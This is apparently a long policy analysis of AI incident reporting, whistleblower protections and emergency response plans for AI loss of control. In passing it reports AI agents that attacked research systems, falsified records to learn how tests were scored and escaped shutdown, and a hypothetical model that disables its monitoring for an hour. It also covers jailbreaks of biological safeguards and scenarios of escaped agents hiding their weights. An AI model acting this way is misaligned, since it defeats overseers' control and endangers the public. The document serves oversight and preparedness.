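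The answers also determine whom to tell. Other developers should be told within hours about a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its presentation at the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warned governments not to let routine sharing trigger reporting duties by accident, and not to set deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

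Developers have an obvious interest in longer deadlines, and OpenAI's wait to complete its analysis of the Medicare breach shows the drawback. A short first notice followed by updates would meet most of the objection. The Forum also warned that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond. That warning is harder to dismiss, because Australia took nine days to pass on OpenAI's email.

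### Candour and liability

A good incident report covers what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that the same details would be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to stop its safety team from writing down everything that would make the report useful.

On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications by telling companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The force had no statute behind it. It called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty for failing to comply, according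 to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Including jailbreaks would cover the misuse cases that the ten practices leave out.

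The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Reuters reported this discussion in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), carried by The Express Tribune. According to a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the task force also urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The Reuters story does not mention the 12 months.

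The accounts disagree about whom the advice protects. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says it encourages regulators not to punish AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Reuters and the think tank say it protects organizations that suffer attacks. Their version is more likely because their accounts are independent and it fits the force's concern with infrastructure.

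On that reading, the force was consistent, because it threatened the companies whose models cause incidents and offered relief to the victims. But one company can be in both groups, as when OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems in July. A developer in that position could try to claim the relief for an incident that its own model caused, so the agencies would have to specify which role counts.

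Twelve months is also short, because people can file lawsuits years after the event, and flexibility from regulators does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Companies that share information about digital threats already have some protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that law was due to expire in December 2026.

Nobody knows how much an admission would cost a developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules, but the legal experts Eastland cites doubt that it is strong enough. Few precedents address who pays when an agent causes damage, or how careful a developer has to be. Fischer and Presta add that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted by itself. Even if the law is weak, a cautious lawyer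 who cannot estimate a company's risk will usually advise it to say less.

Full immunity would be a mistake, because it would remove one of the few financial reasons to prevent incidents. A better safe harbour would protect the report but leave the event open to legal action. A victim could still sue and prove the case from logs and witnesses, but could not use the company's early report as an admission of fault. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests adding a financial incentive to a similar safe harbour. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

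### What aviation does with near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings between airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to their regulator. The system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

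At least two analysts read each report within about three working days. Many of the analysts are former pilots or air traffic controllers. They look first for hazards that need an immediate alert, and they fully analyze only a minority of reports. NASA removes the names before it shares anything.

The legal protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report as evidence in enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA will also waive the penalty for a violation it learns of some other way if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has no other violation in the past five years.

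Several of these features would work for AI. Reports should go to a body that cannot punish, and NIST's AI center is a closer match than the NSA or a task force that has just threatened companies. Protection should require prompt reporting and exclude accidents and crimes, so that nobody can escape punishment for a serious offence by reporting it.

Anonymity would work badly for AI developers because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone in the field could guess which one had 1,200 agents sharing a message board, whereas thousands of pilots could have written any given aviation report. A pilot can also usually explain a mistake from memory, but an engineer may have no idea why a model did something. The FAA's separate scheme for companies is a more realistic template for developers. An airline that discloses its own inadvertent violation before the FAA finds it, and then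 fixes the cause, normally receives a letter instead of a fine.

Aviation is only one precedent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats whether reports should go to a regulator or a non-regulator as one of the main design questions. It also considers requiring reports above a threshold and accepting voluntary reports below it. This combination would suit AI well, since a company would have to report a confirmed escape but could report an open network route in confidence.

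### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, would go further and make near-miss reports compulsory. Its September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, argues that current rules do not reliably reveal incidents or make companies learn from them. Most of the year's cases became public through voluntary disclosures, victims, government testers or independent researchers.

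Kara makes seven recommendations. Besides near misses, the reporting rules should cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. Governments should require independent investigations of serious events, which the EU does not currently require. They should specify which data developers must keep, and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it. They should test safe harbours for candid early reports. Finally, developers should have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone should check that they do so and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

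The rules on data and tracing may matter most because the others depend on them. Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident from logs that a company has deleted. Hugging Face announced its break-in five days before OpenAI publicly linked its own agents to the incident. With a reliable way to trace agents, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI the same day.

Compulsory reporting of near misses is the recommendation most open to objection. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a vague standard for a legal duty, which would make over-reporting more likely. A company might also stop looking for near misses to avoid having to report them. A government could start with a short list of compulsory cases, such as a blocked attempt to copy weights or to disable a monitor, and leave the rest to a confidential channel until officials know how many reports to expect.

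### Why near misses matter more for loss of control

Misuse usually leaves traces that police, doctors and victims can investigate even if the developer says nothing. Governments can also learn from their long experience of real attacks.

There is no such experience with severe loss of control, and it might leave no chance to learn afterwards, so nearly all the evidence has to come from smaller control incidents and near misses. Most of those are recorded only in company logs. Near-miss reports from developers should therefore matter more to a government concerned with extinction than to one concerned only with attacks that kill 50 people.

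Near misses are also easier to investigate than disasters, because at least one control worked and the evidence usually survives.

Still, the aviation comparison is weakest for judging severity. Investigators know which close calls between aircraft are dangerous because they can compare them with real crashes. Nobody can compare a near miss in AI control with a severe loss of control, so any severity score will rest on reasoning about what might have happened next. A fall in reports would also be ambiguous, because companies might have improved their controls or become less candid, or their agents might have become better at avoiding detection.

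Staged incidents could help separate these explanations. The federal guidance already recommends drills, and an outside tester could arrange a harmless breakout without telling the company's monitoring team when it will happen. If the team misses it, or notices it but sends no report, officials would have reason to distrust that company's low numbers.

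## Whistleblower protections

Even a confidential reporting scheme works only if the company knows about an event and chooses to report it. Employees can tell a government what their company has missed, misjudged or concealed. Anyone at OpenAI who disagreed with letting the tests continue in June 2026 could have warned officials weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, an employee could also have told Australia about the Medicare breach, roughly a month before OpenAI did.

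An employee who speaks up may lose their job, and sometimes company shares worth far more than a year's pay. Whistleblower laws reduce that risk by banning retaliation, but they usually protect only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients.

### Disputes at AI companies

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

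That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

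In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to these objections and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that anyone in that position would find it very hard to prove retaliation.

These cases cannot show how common the problem is, because an agreement that keeps someone quiet produces no public dispute. There is little official data yet, but from 1 January 2027 California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that employees have few concerns or that they don't trust the protection.

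### How SB 53 protects employees

California's SB 53 gives its main protection to "covered employees", which it defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody yet knows how many people that includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team.

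The whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law leave out contractors, although a court might treat a long-term, full-time contractor as an employee. This is a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to run safety evaluations and to attack models in search of weaknesses. Early drafts included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

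To be protected, a covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The employee is still protected if that belief turns out to be wrong. Catastrophic risk has the same threshold here as in the company's own reporting duties, but the harm does not have to have happened, so an employee can report a danger that the company has no duty to report.

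The employee may report to the Attorney General, who runs a hotline, or a federal authority. Inside the company, the employee may report to a superior or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, or journalists and foreign bodies such as AISI.

SB 53 bans retaliation for these reports and bans contracts that prevent them. An agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused could no longer stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but it could still stop the employee from criticizing the company in public, which Kokotajlo wanted to remain free to do.

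An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and need only show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can temporarily block a dismissal and award legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so a lawsuit is the main deterrent. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking a proper time limit for bringing a claim.

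These rules would probably not have helped the executive OpenAI fired in January, whatever the real reason was. Her reported concerns about child safety and a product launch do not fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee who made a report every month on what they are doing about it, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director the employee accuses. The Institute for Law & AI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a hunch, and whose name then gets out, may therefore have no claim if the developer retaliates.

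Employees outside the covered group rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 expanded what they can report by making it illegal for a frontier developer to hide a critical safety incident or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and for a large one to ignore its own published safety framework. The general law now protects even a salesperson or an accountant who reports one of these violations.

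### Two invented employees

Suppose a biologist at a large frontier developer tests a chatbot's safeguards against biological weapons. She finds a trick that reliably gets around them, and her manager decides to release the model anyway.

If she is on the payroll, she is almost certainly a covered employee. She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the flaw creates a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A contagious pathogen could meet that test, but a poison likely to kill 20 people would not. The company might argue that SB 53 excludes the risk because the same information is available elsewhere, or that chatbots give beginners little practical help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices would support the second argument. She does not have to disprove it, because she needs only reasonable cause for her belief.

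She could take her evidence to the Attorney General or to a federal body such as CAISI. SB 53 would not protect her if she warned AISI, which tests this kind of safeguard, or a rival company whose model had the same flaw.

If she did the same work as a contractor, she would probably have no protection, no matter how dangerous the flaw was or who she told.

Suppose an engineer at the same company maintains the computers used for internal trials. The logs show that a model switched off its monitoring software, worked unobserved for an hour and switched the software back on. His managers say it was a bug.

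A worker whose job is to keep the machines running is a covered employee only if a court reads that term broadly. He might not find out how a court will read it until he has lost his job and sued.

Even if he is covered, he has to connect that hour to a danger to more than 50 people. The law lists "evading the control of its frontier developer" as one route to catastrophic risk, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely such an episode is to lead to mass deaths, whereas the biologist can at least point to the known effects of a pathogen.

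If the engineer is not covered, he needs a violation to report. The obvious one would be the company's failure to report that a model deceived its developer, but the company's duty to report excludes tests designed to elicit deception. If the trial was meant to find out whether the model would evade monitoring, the company owed the state no report, and the engineer has little to report either. He might still be able to report a breach of the company's published framework if it promised to investigate such events. Companies write these frameworks themselves, however, and a vague promise leaves employees with less to report.

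The engineer also has no clearly suitable place to report. The Attorney General may not have staff who can interpret the engineer's logs, and has no clear mandate to step in if nobody has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services could compare his account with the company's summaries of risk from internal use, but SB 53 does not protect him if he reports a danger there that involves no violation. The Attorney General may, however, pass his report on to that office.

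### Other states and the European Union

New York's legislature originally included a whistleblower section in the RAISE Act. It protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the Attorney General. The amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the section, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

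The loss may be less severe than it looks, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects contractors and people who report dangers that are not illegal. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers significant harm to even one person. Both hypothetical employees might be better protected there than in California.

Illinois has both an AI-specific law and a general whistleblower law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in force from 1 January 2027, copies California's definition of a covered employee and adds the state emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports. It creates no new right to sue. The state's general Whistleblower Act is more helpful, because it protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's practice poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health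 or safety. Under that act, the engineer would not need to be on a safety team or estimate how many people could die. Illinois therefore protects reports about more than legal violations, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that does.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives who might face retaliation over the report, which would matter where both partners in a couple work in AI.

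The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since August 2026 the directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A report must concern a breach of the law, but Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so weak biological safeguards could be a breach before anyone gets hurt. The engineer's case is less certain because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

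The directive's other weakness is that it may not protect people who work outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but the directive works through the laws of EU member states, which may not be able to stop a Californian employer from firing him.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
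| California general law | Any employee | A violation of the law |
| New York general law | Employees and contractors | A violation, or a danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois general law | Any employee | A violation, or a substantial and specific danger |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants and relatives | A breach of the AI Act |
| Federal bill, not enacted | Employees and contractors, current and former | A violation, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

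### Proposals in Congress

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers as well as violations, but only for government employees. In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* to fill this gap in the private sector.

The bill would solve most of the hypothetical employees' problems. It covers contractors and workers in any role, and it has no 50-death threshold. They could report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system. Permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress.

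A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. Companies could not use a contract to make employees give up these rights or go to private arbitration first.

Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, supported the bill in a letter, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action after the Senate referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, thought this was the proposal's best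 chance of a vote.

A competing proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would turn the leading state rules against retaliation into national standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, however, the draft protects employees who report violations of federal AI laws but omits the California and Illinois requirements to tell employees their rights and provide an anonymous reporting channel.

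The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If courts applied that clause to SB 53's employee provisions, Californians could lose the right to report a danger that breaks no law. Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already published a coalition letter arguing that Congress must never override state laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protection.

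On 9 October 2026 three House members introduced another bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office timed its announcement, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), to a film about Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Facebook. The bill's protections would not depend on how much computing power a company had used to train a model.

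### Who should receive the evidence

Evidence of loss of control may exist only in a company's logs. Whoever receives a whistleblower's report has to understand how the company runs its agents and act quickly to preserve the logs, which the agents may try to falsify. The EU AI Office and CAISSI are better suited to this than a general hotline. California could do something similar by adding its Office of Emergency Services to the permitted recipients and hiring engineers to work there.

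When a whistleblower reports a weapons risk, the evidence can be dangerous. A transcript in which a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen would be useful to a terrorist, and every official who forwards it creates another copy. An employee's first message should describe the flaw without the instructions, so that someone with a security clearance and a secure system can collect the full evidence.

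Secrecy also creates legal problems for whistleblowers. The federal bill protects only "lawful" disclosures, so it probably wouldn't protect an employee who sent classified test results to an official who lacked clearance. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could affect staff on defence projects. None of these laws names a cleared recipient for reports of AI weapons risks, so employees have to guess who may lawfully read the evidence and could commit a crime if they guess wrong.

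### Objections

Companies worry that whistleblowers will expose trade secrets. SB 53 limits this risk by protecting only reports to officials and colleagues, and by giving employee reports the same confidentiality as company incident reports. The risk is greater under the federal bill, because a member of Congress might have political reasons to publicize what an employee revealed. A bill could reduce this risk by requiring congressional offices to keep technical details confidential.

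False alarms are another drawback. The biologist might overestimate a chatbot's usefulness, and the engineer's managers might be right that it was a bug. An official would then spend days on a mistaken report, and the company would have to answer questions about it. Limiting protection to safety staff should make reports better informed, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges, but it also excludes people who see things the safety staff do not. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill pays rewards, so employees have no financial reason to exaggerate. It is better for a government to accept some mistaken reports, which officials can check and dismiss, than to miss real problems because employees were afraid to report them.

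General employment law in New York and Illinois protects more people than a frontier AI law modelled on SB 53 would, so some employers could reasonably argue that existing law is enough there. That argument fails in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, because the state's general law covers only reports of legal violations. California could extend that law to contractors and to reports of any substantial and specific danger. This would protect workers in every industry and make SB 53's special category of covered employee largely unnecessary.

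## Emergency plans: from the first alert to recovery

A warning helps only if the person who receives it knows what to do next. OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue in June 2026 despite a correct alert, and Australian officials took days to pass on news of the Medicare breach.

An emergency response plan sets out in advance what to do next, and it needs a trigger, the condition that puts it into effect. A draft of the US National Cyber Incident Response Plan grades incidents from zero to five, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. At level three, or "orange", officials expect a measurable effect on areas such as public safety or the economy. Level five, or "black", means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. If a plan lists whom to call at each level, the duty officer only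 has to decide which level applies.

An emergency plan names a lead agency, so that two departments do not each wait for the other to act. Its chain of command sets out who may approve which measures, and who takes over if that person is unavailable. The plan lists contacts' names and phone numbers, with a backup channel in case an intruder is reading the usual one. Staff then have to rehearse the most important actions, because a shutdown procedure that nobody has tried may not work.

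The last part of an emergency plan is a test for when to end the emergency. The World Health Organization normally declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest incubation period. A similar rule should have kept OpenAI from resuming its runs on 7 July.

### Two proposals for loss of control

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the US research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in detection, escalation and containment. On detection, they found no agreement about which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. They also found that governments relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring.

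They found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain a system, and that any containment measure may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

They recommend, among other things, a shared definition of loss of control, tracking of computing resources, and escalation protocols that developers practise regularly. They also asked governments to consider compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protection, which several US states have since introduced in some form. The threshold is still missing, and it may be the most important item on the list, since nothing made the people who received OpenAI's alert stop the tests.

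Gruetzemacher starts later, when a system is already out of control, and deliberately leaves out detection and verification. His May 2026 framework separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against its overseers, from accidental loss of control. In an accident, thousands of AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than any supervisor can follow, although none is trying to escape.

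For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. US stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

An adversarial system requires escalation instead, because it could adapt to a circuit breaker or wait for someone to reset it. People authorize each step, and more senior officials approve the more damaging ones. Every measure stays in place until responders verify that it is safe to lift. Both approaches have three severity classes.

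| Class | Cost of containment | Adversarial system | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disrupts one data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checkpoints |
| 1 | Restricts critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
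| 2 | Shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Switching off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Class 2 measures could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would allow them only when humanity is about to lose power over its future, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that such evidence may not arrive in time.

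He also proposes choosing a class by the rule that the damage justifying a measure should be roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting off a region's network would cost $20 billion and an escaped agent has so far done $1 billion of damage. Officials who count only past damage would wait, but if they believe there is a 10% chance that the agent will go on to do $500 billion of damage, the expected loss is $50 billion and they should cut the network now. The rule is therefore sensible only if officials also forecast future damage, and that forecast would be largely guesswork.

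Responders would also have to tell an accident from an adversary during the incident, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges is an unsolved problem. The Hugging Face agents would have been hard to classify because they coordinated and falsified records, but mostly to find out how a test was scored. A cautious plan could trip a circuit breaker at once and then treat the incident as adversarial, with no reset until someone had checked.

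Containment stops a system from operating freely but may not remove it. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a separate step, threat neutralization, before anyone lifts the restrictions. In his example, a system splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are ending, the program restarts the system. He expects a system spread out like this to run very slowly.

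One possible remedy, which Gruetzemacher takes from Michael Vermeer of RAND, is to use another AI system to hunt the escaped one. To be effective, it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so the government could end up with two systems it could not control. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be far more reliable, but so expensive that Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do it short of a near-existential disaster.

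Recovery has to repair the damage from the containment as well as from the incident. This is why he stresses resilience measures such as food reserves, medical supplies and backup power. A leader who knows that the country can survive a week without its networks is more likely to cut them when necessary. He also suggests that robots should need regular cryptographic permission from computers under human control, enforced by a hardware check that software cannot override.

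Gruetzemacher argues that resilience would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because the outcome would be harder to predict. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether a system would reason this way. But resilience measures such as food reserves and backup power would also be useful in an earthquake or a war, so a government could want them even if it doubts the deterrence argument.

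### Who has to act

Private companies control most of these measures. The developer can stop its own copies of a model and cancel the agent's passwords and access keys. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to write a control policy that sets out the intended response to each of several scenarios, and to automate its enforcement. Automation can save hours, but only on computers the developer runs. Even there, a shutdown can miss a running copy, as OpenAI's did in July.

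If the agent has moved to rented servers, the cloud provider has to act. It can suspend the account, isolate the machines and preserve their disks for investigators. But the agent may look like an ordinary paying customer who uses a lot of processors, so the provider needs the developer to tell it what to look for.

Network operators can block traffic to particular addresses or cut off a region. Blocking a few addresses does little against an agent that can rent new ones, and cutting off a region harms everyone there. Gruetzemacher notes that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult and a partial one would probably not stop a system from spreading. Either measure could miss copies on home computers.

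The government owns few of these controls. Its main jobs are to give every company the same technical description, settle disputes about who bears the cost, and contact other governments if the servers are abroad. Whether it can order a company to act depends on its shutdown powers.

### What national plans exist

Alongside its commitment on incident response, the US AI Action Plan instructs NIST to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment for response teams, such as "fly-away kits" that a team can carry to the site of an incident. Raunak and Cihon quote this instruction in their slides.

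Raunak and Cihon divide AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. American planning is further along for attacks. CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and agencies should share information about them. The playbook's definition of an incident, as quoted in the slides, covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and the systems connected to it, so it would not include a terrorist getting biological advice from a chatbot. In May 2026 NIST was still planning its recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

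The national cyber plan could cover an escaped agent that was doing visible damage. CISA released a draft update of the plan in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. The plan's scale grades an incident mainly by its expected consequences, so an agent that had copied itself to a foreign server but was doing nothing might rate only a zero or a one. For loss of control, a second trigger based on what the system has managed to do would be more useful.

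Carey (2026), in *GAO*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four major chatbots and found that they produced plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid. A senator plans a hearing in January 2027. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a written plan, but fire and ambulance services still have reason to prepare, and they could use similar material to decide what to train for.

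The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. According to the announcement, such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise. Ministers will also consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services, including against loss of control.

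Britain has started to write a plan for AI agents but has not announced a finished one. It can build on its general emergency system, in which a lead department takes charge of each kind of emergency and ministers coordinate the response to the worst ones in COBR, the government's crisis committee. The technology department, the Cabinet Office or the security services could plausibly lead the response to an escaped agent, so the government needs to choose the lead in advance.

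China has gone furthest in putting AI into its general emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the country's Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that the country should establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

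TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and set out what a company should do in each of the four phases. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

These guidelines are more detailed than anything the US or British government has published for AI in general, but they are aimed at companies that provide a service. They would suit an incident in which a chatbot helps an attacker better than one in which an agent escapes during training. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

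Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to extra precautions if its model crosses a dangerous threshold in tests. A voluntary version from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can halt development or release. Zhang and colleagues compare such policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The policies would strengthen the first two phases of China's system but do much less for rescue and recovery.

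### What the exercises found

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The scenario opened with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

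The players' main difficulty was that the right response depended on who the attacker was. They wanted to prepare for a possible Chinese move against Taiwan if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could not easily do both.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. A plan could authorize these in advance, so nobody would have to wait for investigators to identify the attacker.

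Players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they did not know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. They asked for a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, probably with help from AI companies, and for communications that an AI could not compromise. Some would have encouraged the public to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the response.

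Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations, and only the fourth session consisted entirely of current and former officials. The designers decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely that is. It also cannot show that the tools the players asked for would work. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players some of those tools in future runs to see whether they help.

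*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later series of exercises about misuse, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the cabinet could no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company.

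The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no baseline assessment of which essential services were most exposed, and had to rely on the developer's own account of its model. Because the state had funded that developer, acting against it meant admitting a failure. They found that specific advice to the most exposed organizations was more useful than a general warning or silence.

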